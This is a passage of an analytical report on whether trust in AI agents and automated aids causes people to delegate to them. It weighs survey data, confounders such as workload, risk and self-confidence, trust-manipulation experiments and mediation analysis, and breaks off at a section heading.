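The rise in automatic approval also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because it could happen if people who approve requests manually are more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If 50 of the other 80 tire of the permission requests and quit, 20 of the remaining 50 people use automatic approval. The rate has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, though nobody has changed a setting or come to trust the agent more.

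This kind of selection may have affected the data on automatic approval. Those data come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to a caption in the copy of Anthropic's report on newsmode MarketNews. Anthropic published the report the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. Following each user's settings over time would remove this problem, but Anthropic would still need to ask those users about their trust.

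The meaning of the setting has also changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that several of the company's plans now start in a mode that lets the agent work for longer without interruption. Users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests, which Anthropic, like Gomes and McPeak, attributes partly to habit. Programmers on these plans used to have to change the setting to delegate more, but now they do so by leaving it alone. If researchers compare records from before and after the change, they may see a jump in delegation that has nothing to do with trust.

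### Why trust can fall while use rises

Surveys of software developers show the opposite of the trend Anthropic inferred. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who said they trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

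The two survey questions do not closely measure trust in an agent or delegation to it. Trust here means a belief about accuracy, and "use" includes asking a chatbot to explain an error message. Far fewer developers used agents than AI tools in general. Only 31 per cent used agents, and 38 per cent had no plans to, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*.

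Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In 2026 the survey changed its question to ask about "AI tools or AI agents" used at work, which makes it hard to compare use with earlier years.

Even if they were perfectly accurate, these surveys could not show how a person's trust affects their use of AI tools, because they compare totals for two years and do not follow individuals. Average trust among users may fall because people who always doubted the tools have started using them, even though no individual's trust has fallen. Or everyone may trust the tools slightly less but use them more because their employers have bought licences.

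The figures are even compatible with a strong effect of trust. The fall in trust from 43 to 33 per cent could have reduced use by five percentage points if better tools, employers' demands and other changes added thirteen, producing the observed rise of eight. The figures fit equally well if trust had no effect on use and those other changes added eight points.

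## What could produce the correlation if trust had no effect?

If trust had no effect on delegation, a common cause could still make the two correlate. The reliability that people see for themselves is an obvious candidate, and a small model shows how large a correlation it could produce. Suppose we measure everything in standardised units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and that

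trust = 0.6 × seen reliability + other causes of trust

delegation = 0.5 × seen reliability + other causes of delegation

The other causes are unrelated to reliability and to each other. Trust doesn't appear in the second line, so if an advertisement persuaded a programmer to trust her agent more, she wouldn't delegate more. Yet trust and delegation correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, twice the average Patton found in studies of automation.

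The correlation would disappear if researchers compared only programmers who had seen the same reliability. But their measure of what each programmer had seen would contain error. If half the variation in that measure were error, adjusting for the measure would still leave trust with an apparent effect of about 0.18, which researchers could easily mistake for a real one.

The second line of the model assumes that seeing a reliable agent can make the programmer delegate more without changing what she expects of it. Habit could have this effect: if handing over the tests saved her an hour yesterday, she may do it again today without forming any opinion of the agent. But someone who thinks trust matters could reasonably object that what she has seen affects her choices mostly through her expectations. If so, trust is a mediator, and the model is wrong to leave it out.

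### How a real effect can disappear

The opposite mistake is to see no correlation and conclude that trust has no effect. Suppose that difficult tasks make people trust the agent less, because they see it struggle, but also make them delegate more, because they struggle too:

trust = −0.5 × difficulty + other causes of trust

delegation = 0.3 × trust + 0.6 × difficulty + other causes of delegation

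In this example, trust does raise delegation, but the correlation between them is 0.3 + (−0.5 × 0.6) = 0, because programmers with the hardest tasks trust the agent least and need it most. Among programmers with equally difficult tasks, the correlation would be about 0.29.

A factor has to affect both trust and delegation to create a correlation between them or reverse its direction. One that affects only delegation, such as a deadline, just weakens the correlation. If such factors doubled the variance of delegation while the effect of trust stayed the same, a correlation of 0.30 would fall to about 0.21. So when something other than trust is shown to change what people delegate, we still need to know whether it also changes their trust.

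### Self-confidence

Self-confidence is the best-studied alternative to trust, and Patton ran three experiments on it. In the first, about 150 students watched trucks fill with packages and had to dispatch each truck within three seconds once it was full, while also matching package barcodes. They could turn on an alert that signaled when to dispatch and was right for 13 of 15 trucks. They made this choice twice, once when the barcodes were easy to match and once when they were hard.

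Students who never used the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it both times trusted it no more than those who used it once. Self-confidence was more closely related to use. Students who used the alert once were less self-confident than those who never used it, and those who used it both times were the least self-confident.

Patton also subtracted each student's trust from her self-confidence. The gap differed sharply between the groups, and Patton calls it a driving force behind the choice to use automation. But the gap would predict use even if trust were irrelevant, because it is partly a measure of self-confidence. In the third experiment, self-confidence correlated with use at −0.28. If trust varied as much as self-confidence but was unrelated to both self-confidence and use, trust minus self-confidence would still correlate with use at 0.20. The actual correlation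 was 0.32, so trust probably adds some predictive power, though the gap predicts use only slightly better than self-confidence alone.

Whether people use an aid seems to depend on how well they think they can do the task, which may differ from how well they can do it. In the second experiment, 50 people recruited online had to work out which of several ships on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised their accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent. But people who did badly without the aid were no more likely to turn it on than people who did well; the correlation between unaided accuracy and use was 0.007. The correlation between trust and use was 0.25, which is not statistically significant with so few people.

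Self-confidence could produce a correlation between trust and delegation only if it is related to trust. Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which the automation's reliability changed people's trust but not their self-confidence, which suggests that the two can vary separately. If they are unrelated, self-confidence may instead determine whose choices trust can change, as in Lee and Moray's proposal that people use automation when they trust it more than themselves.

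Wiczorek and Meyer, whom Patton also cites, studied an aid that was always present and found that trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Patton suggests that choosing to turn a system on may differ from deciding whether to follow its advice. If so, self-confidence should matter more for delegation to agents than it does in studies of advice.

### Workload and difficulty

Making a task harder can greatly increase delegation without changing trust. In Patton's third experiment, 86 people did the ship task with 2, 15 or 28 ships on the screen. They turned the aid on in 45 per cent of trials with 2 ships, 78 per cent with 15 and 83 per cent with 28. In the group that made this choice with both 2 and 15 ships, average trust barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.21, while average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43.

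Patton chose the number of ships, so the extra ships caused the increase in use. Trust didn't change, so it cannot explain the increase. The results do not show what would have happened if trust had changed.

Patton also tried to predict use from several factors at once. Trust was a significant predictor alongside self-confidence and people's ratings of workload and difficulty, but not after Patton added the number of ships. This is weak evidence against an effect of trust. However, Patton does not report the size of the estimate for trust after adding ships, and the earlier estimate was only just significant (p = 0.03), so a small change could have made it non-significant.

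People may also have to notice that they are struggling before they ask for help. In the first experiment, harder barcodes reduced the share of trucks that students dispatched on time from 63 to 57 per cent, but barely changed their self-confidence or their use of the alert. Patton tried to test the role of perception directly by showing some people two ships and others 28 before they all saw fifteen. He expected fifteen to seem harder after two, but both groups rated fifteen ships about equally difficult, so the test could not show whether perception matters.

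Workload affects trust in some studies, though not always in the same direction. Patton describes a study by Chien and colleagues in which people with a heavier workload trusted the automation more and acted on its warnings more. That fits the model in which a common cause creates a correlation. In another study, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, but they also spent less time watching it. They may have stopped checking a system they distrusted because they were short of attention, much as in the model where difficulty hides the effect of trust.

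In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who managed four simulated tasks at once. The aviators could switch on automation for each task either on their own initiative, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. They completed one trust questionnaire before the experiment and another after each of four five-minute trials.

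Neither questionnaire predicted delegation, responses to prompts or how long the automation was on. Delegation varied widely by task. Aviators delegated resource management in 87 per cent of trials and target tracking in 75 per cent, but communications in only 37 per cent and system monitoring in 35 per cent. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that the situation, not self-reported trust, drove the use of automation. Their data support the claim about the situation better than the claim about trust. With 17 people, the correlation between delegation and a trust score taken once has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a correlation like the 0.15 in Patton's review would usually not be detected.

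The later questionnaire also gave one score for the whole trial, although the aviators were using automation for four tasks. An aviator might have delegated tracking because he trusted the automation to track targets, but handled communications himself because he did not trust it with them. His single score would not show this difference, so his choices would seem to depend only on the task.

### When reliability changes but trust does not

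Reliability is the common cause in the first model, but it does not always change trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people whether pictures made of coloured squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49, so it was hard to tell. Participants answered, saw an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 300 trials, the reliability of the recommendations rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other.

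Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust stayed about the same in both groups. But when people disagreed with the aid, the share of cases in which they switched to its answer rose by about two percentage points per block of 50 trials in the first group and fell by about three in the second. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant by itself.

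The way Holland and colleagues measured dependence may partly explain how people could follow the aid more as it improved without trusting it more. They counted only trials in which the aid disagreed with the participant's first answer. If the aid was always right, the participant was wrong in all of these trials, but if it was right half the time, she was right in many of them and probably felt surer of her answer.

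Suppose a user's first answers are right 70 per cent of the time, and she switches in 50 per cent of disagreements when she was wrong but only 35 per cent when she was right. With an aid that is right half the time, she would switch in about 40 per cent of disagreements. With a perfect aid, she would switch in 50 per cent, because the aid would disagree with her only when she was wrong. This rise of about 10 points is close to the size of the changes that Holland and colleagues found, and it would occur even if her trust stayed the same and she didn't notice that the aid had improved.

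Holland and colleagues followed up a similar experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which trust fell in both groups even though the aid improved for one of them. People's performance still rose and fell with the aid's reliability. This seems to be stronger evidence against an effect of trust, because the group with the improving aid trusted it less but seems to have relied on it at least as much. But Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure reliance directly. Trust could also have had an effect if the aid's improvement increased reliance by more than the fall in trust reduced it.

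### Risk

Risk can change trust and use together. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 drivers in a simulated car that could drive itself on the motorway while they watched videos. The first drive was in sunshine. The second was in heavy rain, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

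Average trust fell from 5.72 in one drive to 3.77 in the other, on a seven-point scale. Drivers took manual control 3.32 times on average, up from 1.32, and spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the video, down from 42 per cent. If we pooled the two drives, the differences in these averages alone would produce a correlation of about −0.34 between trust and taking control, even if the two were unrelated within each drive.

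Trust and the decision to take over may still have been related. Drivers may have taken over because the rain and the swerving made them trust the car less. They may also have taken over because a mistake would now have worse consequences, whatever they thought of the car. Both explanations predict the same averages. The swerves also gave drivers evidence that the automation was worse, so the experiment changed more than the risk.

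All the drivers had the easy drive first, so order effects are harder to rule out. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have worked against their result, because trust usually rises with experience. They may be right, but drivers could also have grown tired or bored by the second drive.

In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately, and drivers watched the road more. Among drivers whose car failed early, trust kept rising for some time after the automation recovered, but monitoring showed no similar gradual return. Trust and monitoring may really recover at different speeds, but Ebinger and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data.

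### Availability, mandates and control

People also use systems they trust little because nothing better is available. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students about where they go for help. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them, often for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI systems but used them often, because they could ask in private and at any hour. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

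The interviews by Pal and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that trust and reliance may operate independently. They compare human experts with AI, which differ in convenience as well as in how much students trust them. A student might ask AI ten questions a week because it is convenient, but ask fifteen if she trusted it more. We cannot determine whether she would from eight students' accounts of their own habits.

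Availability probably affects reliance much more than it affects trust. A student may use a chatbot at two in the morning because no other help is available, but the hour gives them no reason to think it is better at mathematics. If availability has little effect on trust, it can explain why people rely on a source they distrust, but not why people who trust AI more use it more.

Similarly, if a company requires its programmers to have an agent write all their tests, their trust can't affect whether they delegate that work. Patton cites a review in which Hoff and Bashir argue that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide. Trust may still affect how carefully the programmers read the tests. Patton suggests that people who must depend on a system they distrust may watch it more closely and find the work more stressful.

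A mandate to use agents can also contribute to the correlation. Suppose companies with better agents are more likely to require their use. Programmers at those companies would trust their agents more because the agents are better, and delegate more because they have to. A survey across companies would then find a correlation even if nobody's trust had affected any decision. Comparing programmers within each company would help rule out this explanation.

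Some people want to keep a task or get rid of it for reasons unrelated to how well a machine would do it. Lubars and Tan found that some people want to keep bedtime stories for themselves, and Patton suggests that drivers may switch on a self-driving system so that they can eat breakfast. These motives affect trust only indirectly, if at all. But a general liking for being in charge might be a common cause, making someone both distrust machines and avoid delegating to them.

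Ranes and colleagues found some evidence that people's sense of control affects how long they rely on automation. Aviators used automation for more of the task when they switched it on unprompted than when they did so after a prompt. But the prompts appeared only after performance had slipped, when less of the task was left to automate. They also did not measure how much control the aviators wanted.

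### Reluctance to delegate moral decisions

People may refuse to let a machine make a moral decision even if they expect it to decide well. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), participants were less willing to let a machine do a task when it had financial consequences for third parties. Neither their trust in the machine nor how useful they thought it was could explain this reluctance. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) acknowledges that the experiment could not determine the cause of the reluctance.

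*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reports that people objected to such decisions even when the outcomes were good. It also tested limiting the machine to giving advice, and making it seem more expert or more capable of experience. Some of these changes showed promise, but none easily removed the aversion.

Moral stakes could also encourage delegation. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) report that people who harm others may escape punishment more easily if they delegate the decision to a machine. Someone who delegates for that reason need not trust the machine, and might even choose one she expects to do harm if she gains from the harm and others blame her less for it.

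### Which findings count against trust

Most of this evidence is compatible with Lee and See's view, as quoted by Patton, that trust "guides, but does not determine, reliance". They never claimed that trust was the only cause, so a programmer who delegates more because she is overloaded does not refute them.

The reply answers every finding in which delegation changed and trust stayed the same. These include the results from Patton's extra ships and Holland and colleagues' changing aid. Another comes from Patton's first experiment, where students who did the truck task by hand before trying the alert chose the alert more often than those who tried the alert first. The gap between trust and self-confidence was about the same in both groups. These findings show that things other than trust affect delegation, which Lee and See accept.

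Cases where trust differs and delegation does not are stronger evidence against an effect of trust. This was true of the aviators and of the participants in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiment, who trusted some decision aids more but relied on all of them equally. In Patton's truck task, students who used the alert twice trusted it no more than those who used it once. Gogoll and Uhl's result also counts to some extent, because they looked for an effect of trust on a choice to delegate and could not explain the choice by trust. But these studies either had few participants or could have missed an effect that another factor cancelled, so they make a large and general effect of trust less likely without ruling out a modest one.

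If defenders of the claim that trust increases delegation can explain away any weak correlation by pointing to workload, risk or self-confidence, no correlation could count against them. But their claim makes a testable prediction. When people are free to delegate and trust an agent about as much as they trust themselves, raising their trust in the agent without changing the agent, the task or the stakes should lead them to delegate more.

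## When an experiment changes people's trust, does their delegation change?

In some experiments that raised people's trust in a system, people also relied on it more. In others, people trusted the system more but didn't rely on it more, and some attempts to change trust failed.

Researchers can't assign a person a level of trust, so they assign something they expect to affect it. They have mainly tried four things. The examples below show how each would work with a programmer and her coding agent.

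| What chance decides | An experiment with a coding agent | What else may change delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's real performance | Half the programmers get a version that makes fewer errors | Less repair work, faster results |
| Information about the agent | Everyone gets the same agent, but only half see its success rate | Knowledge of which tasks suit it, hints about what the researcher wants |
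| The agent's manner | For half, the same agent has a name and a friendly tone | Enjoyment, politeness, longer messages to read |
| The user's state | Half watch a cheerful film first | Appetite for risk, attention, energy |

Experiments that change an agent's actual performance cannot isolate the effect of trust, because programmers also have a reason to delegate more when there are fewer errors to fix. Experiments can keep performance the same and randomize only what programmers hear about the agent, how it addresses them, or what mood they are in. Any difference in delegation must then come from what the programmers think or feel, and trust is one possible explanation.

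Some experiments vary both an AI's performance and what people are told about it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to detect lies in transcripts with help from an AI that was right in 20, 40 or 60 per cent of cases. The researchers told some participants the AI's accuracy before their final guess. Those told "20 per cent" also received worse advice than those told "60 per cent", so a difference between these two groups could come from either the information or the advice. Comparing informed and uninformed people who had the same AI avoids this problem.

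Whatever the researchers assign, the change in reliance has two parts:

change in reliance = (effect of trust × change in trust) + everything else the treatment did

If trust and reliance both rise, the increase in trust could have raised reliance, or the experiment could have raised it in some other way. If trust rises and reliance does not, either trust has little effect on reliance or something else has offset that effect. If trust does not change, the experiment cannot test whether trust affects reliance, even if the effect is strong.

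### Trust moved and behaviour followed

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), the largest of these experiments, asked 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The groups differed mainly in one sentence of the instructions. Some people read that the model had been right for 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large set of daters, while others saw no figure. Everyone judged the same forty cases and saw the same predictions.

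The researchers did this without lying. They built four models with those four accuracies that happened to agree on the forty cases.

The stated accuracy affected both how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted the model, on a scale from 1 to 10. A later paper, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), reports the size of the change in behaviour. With no stated accuracy, people's final answers agreed with the model's in about 75 per cent of cases. Stating an accuracy of 60 or 70 per cent made no difference, but stating 90 or 95 per cent raised agreement to about 80 per cent.

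The rise of five points looks small because many people agreed with the model before they saw its prediction. Without a stated accuracy, people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer 30 per cent of the time. If everyone who first agreed kept their answer, about 64 per cent of first answers must have matched the model's. For final agreement to reach 80 per cent, people who first disagreed would have to switch about 44 per cent of the time.

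Halfway through, participants learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. Once they knew the model had been right in 80 per cent of cases, its stated accuracy mattered less. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still affected people who had seen the model get everything right, but it had at most a very small effect on people who had seen it get only 55 per cent right. A paper by He and colleagues describes the effect as "canceled out" by what people observed, which is a stronger claim than Yin and colleagues make.

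People rated their trust for each half of the experiment only at the end. Those who remembered often following the model may have concluded that they had trusted it. Random assignment shows that the sentence changed both the ratings and the behaviour, but not that trust changed first.

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) tested something closer to delegation. Forty people spent 17 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway. One group had received an introduction designed to promote trust in the car, and the other had received one designed to lower it. The difference in reported trust was medium-sized, usually about half a standard deviation in psychology. The group with the favourable introduction looked at the road less and at a side task more.

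At one point drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle. Those who had received the favourable introduction took 1.15 seconds longer on average to do so, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If each group had 20 people, chance alone would put all six crashes in the same group about 2 per cent of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, drivers given the favourable introduction had 3.65 and 5 times the odds of overruling the car in two other situations, where taking over was optional. If trusting drivers leave the car in charge, their odds should have been lower. Either the abstract has the direction wrong, or the favourable introduction made people watch less but intervene more.

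De Visser and colleagues (2017) tried to change trust by giving 84 men either oxytocin, a hormone some researchers have linked to trust between people, or a placebo. The men then did a pattern-recognition task with recommendations from agents presented as a computer, an avatar or a human. Oxytocin increased trust in the avatar and compliance with its recommendations, but had little effect on how the men treated the computer or the human.

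*Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (Merritt, 2011) showed people film clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then asked them to screen X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated aid. Happiness increased how much people liked and trusted the aid throughout the task. Early on, only liking predicted how much they relied on it, but later trust did too. People's estimates of the aid's accuracy and of their own had no significant direct effect on reliance at any stage.

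Merritt assigned the clips at random, but not how much people liked or trusted the aid. Her model estimates the effect of trust by comparing people who trusted the aid to different degrees, and these people may have differed in other ways. Her experiment is therefore good evidence that mood affects trust, but its evidence that trust affects reliance is partly correlational.

### Trust moved and behaviour did not

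He and colleagues wondered whether people underuse accurate systems because they don't understand what a stated accuracy means. They had 281 people predict the outcome of loan applications with help from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time, and explained this figure to some of them with an analogy. In a second experiment, they gave 248 people analogies from several areas of life.

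Where the analogies worked, they had a limited effect on how much people said they trusted the system and no significant effect on how much they relied on it. He and colleagues conclude that this is probably because people overestimate their own skill at judging loans. The earlier speed-dating data fit this explanation, since people tended to raise their trust when feedback showed that the model had outperformed them.

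If the explanation is right, the experiment does not rule out an effect of trust on delegation. On Lee and Moray's account, more trust in the system would not change people's choices if they still trusted themselves more than the system.

A small change in trust would also produce only a small change in reliance. If the analogies raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust raised reliance by 0.3 standard deviations, reliance would rise by 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

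He and colleagues found that people with a general tendency to trust automated systems both trusted the one in the study more and relied on it more. This tendency could be a common cause that makes trust and reliance correlate in their data, even though changing trust made no detectable difference to reliance.

### Trust did not move

Merritt's doctoral student Shirase (2026) returned to the question of emotion in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*. Shirase tried to make people feel happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear and gave them an aid for screening X-rays. The attempt worked for some of the emotions, but they had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general tendency to trust strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at first.

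Mood changed trust in Merritt's study, but Shirase's result is a reason to doubt that it does so reliably. Shirase's result doesn't show whether trust changes reliance, because if the emotions didn't change trust, reliance would have stayed the same whether trust was its main cause or had no effect on it.

In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley report that simple changes meant to make an automated agent seem more human did not do so, and did not improve trust in it either. In *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), people saw a human hand as more human-like than two robotic hands that gave the same pointing cues. But how human-like a hand seemed did not predict how much people trusted it once the researchers controlled for its other perceived qualities.

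*Missing Pieces* (2024), a field experiment with gig drivers, varied how a tool displayed its estimates of what drivers would earn. Some drivers saw more detailed estimates and others saw ranges, which the researchers expected to lower trust by making the uncertainty visible. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. More drivers dropped out under some displays than others, so the remaining drivers may no longer have been comparable.

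Trust may have changed even when an experiment finds no statistically significant change. An experiment with 20 people in each group would usually miss a rise in trust of a third of a standard deviation. If reliance also rose, researchers might wrongly conclude that reliance rose without a rise in trust. They need to report how large a change in trust their data can rule out.

Looking only at people whose trust rose can't fix a weak experiment, because it undoes the random assignment. Suppose a favourable message raises trust only among programmers who already wanted to delegate. These programmers would delegate more than everyone who got no message, but they would have done so even without the message.

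Other experiments change trust but don't measure behaviour separately from it. *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust toward an agent*, published in 2025, found that people trusted an agent more when it told them it had helped, but the experiment measured only trust and empathy. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, which had 31 participants, varied how human-like an agent was and its rank in a team. It counted accepting the agent's advice as a sign of trust, so it cannot show whether trust led people to accept the advice.

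### What else the treatment changes

Even when trust and reliance both rise, the treatment may have raised reliance through something other than trust. *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (Eronen, 2020) argues that this is the usual situation in psychology, because an attempt to change one thought or feeling is likely to be "fat-handed", meaning that it changes several things at once. Because psychological measurement is imprecise, researchers also have trouble telling which things changed and by how much.

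The introductions to the self-driving car may be an example. To lower trust, an introduction has to give people a reason for doubt. If it mentions situations that the car can't handle, drivers learn that they may have to act quickly, so they have reason to watch the road whether or not they think worse of the car in general. Similarly, a programmer who reads that her agent is right 95 per cent of the time may decide that checking its work isn't worth the effort.

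Merritt's experiment shows why one random treatment cannot separate two of its effects. Suppose a cheerful film raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, liking by 0.4 and reliance by 0.12. If the film works only through trust and liking, then

0.3 × effect of trust + 0.4 × effect of liking = 0.12

This equation holds if the effect of trust is 0.4 and liking has no effect. It also holds if trust has no effect and the effect of liking is 0.3, or if the effect of trust is 0.2 and the effect of liking is 0.15. More participants would make the three measured figures more precise, but the equation would still have many solutions.

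Oxytocin is an even less precise way to change trust. In *Scientific American*, Choi described a 2005 experiment in which people who sniffed the hormone invested nearly 20 per cent more money in a stranger than people who sniffed a placebo. They did not invest more when a computer took the stranger's place. *Oxytocin and Trust* reports a much larger experiment, with 677 men, that did not find the general effect its researchers had predicted.

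The effect may be limited to certain people. The University of Zurich's August 2026 press release, *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, describes an experiment with 359 men who scored low on a questionnaire about their tendency to trust. Those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger. Ernst Fehr, who worked on this experiment and the 2005 one, says the hormone may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or it may reduce the fear of being cheated. Only the expectation is trust in the sense used here, because a man who is merely less afraid of losing his money is more willing to take a risk without expecting any better of the stranger.

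In another experiment, oxytocin made 28 easily hypnotised people more likely to swear and dance when a hypnotist suggested it. The researchers could not tell whether the hormone had made them trust the hypnotist more, feel less anxious, or respond more readily to what seemed to be expected of them. The last possibility would also be a problem for research on automation, because a participant who wants to please the researcher may both follow the machine's advice and report trusting it.

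A recent study of robots found the opposite association. George Mason University reports that people's oxytocin levels rose when an expressive robot violated social expectations, and that people with higher levels trusted the robot less and were less willing to follow its advice. The researchers measured oxytocin rather than administering it, so it may not have contributed to the lower trust. Ayaz, de Visser and Krueger (2026) add that they studied only young men and one robot design.

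Researchers often include a manipulation check, a measure of whether the treatment changed what they meant it to change. *Making inferential leaps* points out that a good treatment should change the intended state "and only that construct". A trust questionnaire can test only whether trust changed. To test for other changes, researchers would have to measure other likely influences on delegation, such as perceived risk, expected effort and guesses about the purpose of the experiment, and show that the treatment did not affect them, though they would still miss any influence they had not thought of.

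There is some evidence that asking people about their trust makes little difference to how they behave. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who reported their trust switched to the AI's answer in 48.6 per cent of cases, compared with 49.9 per cent for users who did not report it.

Eronen also calls psychological interventions "soft", because they push a variable in some direction without fixing its value. If the two introductions to the car left average trust half a standard deviation apart, and trust followed a bell curve in both groups, a random driver from the more trusting group would trust the car more than a random driver from the other group only about 64% of the time. The average can also hide opposite changes, since a glowing introduction might reassure most people but make a few suspicious.

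These objections would be weaker if quite different treatments, such as a stated accuracy, a friendly manner and a good mood, each raised trust and raised reliance roughly in proportion. A critic would then have to propose a separate side effect for each treatment, and the side effects would all have to match the changes in trust. The results so far are not that consistent. Information changed behaviour in the speed-dating and driving experiments but not in the loan experiments, and mood changed trust in Merritt's study but not in Shirase's.

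### Is expected accuracy part of trust?

One of these side effects is that a programmer who reads that her agent is usually right expects it to be right more often. People who think that trust affects delegation can accept this and reply that the expectation is trust, since trusting a system means expecting it to help.

*The role of individual recognition* describes two kinds of trust that Jøsang and colleagues distinguish. Reliability trust is one party's estimate of the probability that another will do something on which the first party's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to rely on the other party even though things may go badly. Giving people an accuracy figure for an AI agent changes their reliability trust almost by definition. Whether it also changes their decision trust, other than through reliability trust, is a separate question.

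An example shows what turns on the choice. Suppose that delegating a task saves the programmer 30 minutes if the agent gets it right and costs her 90 minutes if it does not. If she thinks the agent will succeed 70 per cent of the time, she expects to lose 6 minutes by delegating:

0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 90 = −6

A report on the agent's past work raises her estimate to 80 per cent. She now expects to gain 6 minutes, so she delegates:

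0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 90 = 6

If trust includes her estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed, a rise in trust caused her to delegate. If trust is a separate attitude, such as a feeling of security or goodwill towards the agent, the report changed her choice without raising her trust.

The reply does not cover every side effect. Suppose that she reads instead about a new undo button, which cuts the cost of a failure from 90 minutes to 50. Her estimate of success stays at 70 per cent, but she again expects to gain 6 minutes:

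0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6

She expects the agent to fail as often as before, but she delegates because a failure would do less harm. A message that mentions the success rate and the undo button would change both her trust and her risk, even on the broad definition.

The definition of trust also affects how to interpret what *Missing Pieces* found among gig drivers. Drivers relied on the tool more when they earned at least as much as it had estimated, even after the researchers adjusted for trust scores (0.625 against 0.411 on the study's measure of reliance). Leaving out the trust scores improved the statistical model, by a standard that penalises unnecessary variables. This suggests that trust hardly mattered if it is separate from perceived accuracy, but if perceived accuracy is part of trust, then one part of trust predicted reliance better than the rest. The researchers did not randomise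 which drivers got estimates that seemed accurate, so the result is a correlation under either definition.

Merritt's results seem to point the other way, since liking and trust predicted reliance while perceived accuracy had no direct effect. But perceived accuracy could still affect reliance indirectly, if people who think an aid is accurate trust it more and therefore rely on it more. This could be true even though perceived accuracy doesn't help predict reliance once trust is in the model.

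This report defines trust so that expected accuracy is a large part of it, but not all of it. By that definition, the speed-dating experiment is fairly good evidence that trust affects whether people follow advice, though participants may have wanted to please the researcher. If trust instead excludes expected accuracy, the experiment provides little evidence about trust. The best remaining evidence then comes from experiments that alter mood or hormones, which have not reliably changed trust.

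## Can mediation analysis show that trust carries the effect of reliability?

Changing a system's reliability alters trust more dependably than changing people's mood or hormones, but it also gives people other reasons to delegate. Researchers therefore use mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of reliability on delegation into the part that passes through a mediator, here trust, and the part that does not. The method spread through psychology after a 1986 paper by Reuben Baron and David Kenny, which *Establishing a causal chain* calls extremely influential.

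Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 200 programmers to the usual coding agent and half to a version that makes fewer errors. After a week, each programmer rates their trust in the agent out of 10, and the researchers count how many of the next ten tasks that programmer delegates to it. The analysis has three steps.

1. Compare trust in the two groups. If the better version raises average trust from 5 to 6.5, the effect of reliability on trust, called path a, is 1.5 points.
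2. Predict delegation from trust and the version together. If, among programmers with the same version, each extra point of trust goes with 0.4 more delegated tasks, path b is 0.4.
3. Multiply the two. The indirect effect, the part that passes through trust, is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 tasks.

If the better version raises delegation by one task in total, the remaining 0.4 tasks are the direct effect. Researchers would then say that trust "partially mediates" the effect of reliability.

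The coin toss justifies a causal reading of the first step and of the total effect of one task, but not of the second step, because nobody assigned the programmers their levels of trust. The second step compares more and less trusting programmers who have the same version, and they may differ in many other ways. Path b therefore has the same weakness as a survey correlation, even though it comes from a randomised experiment.

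### Three explanations of the same numbers

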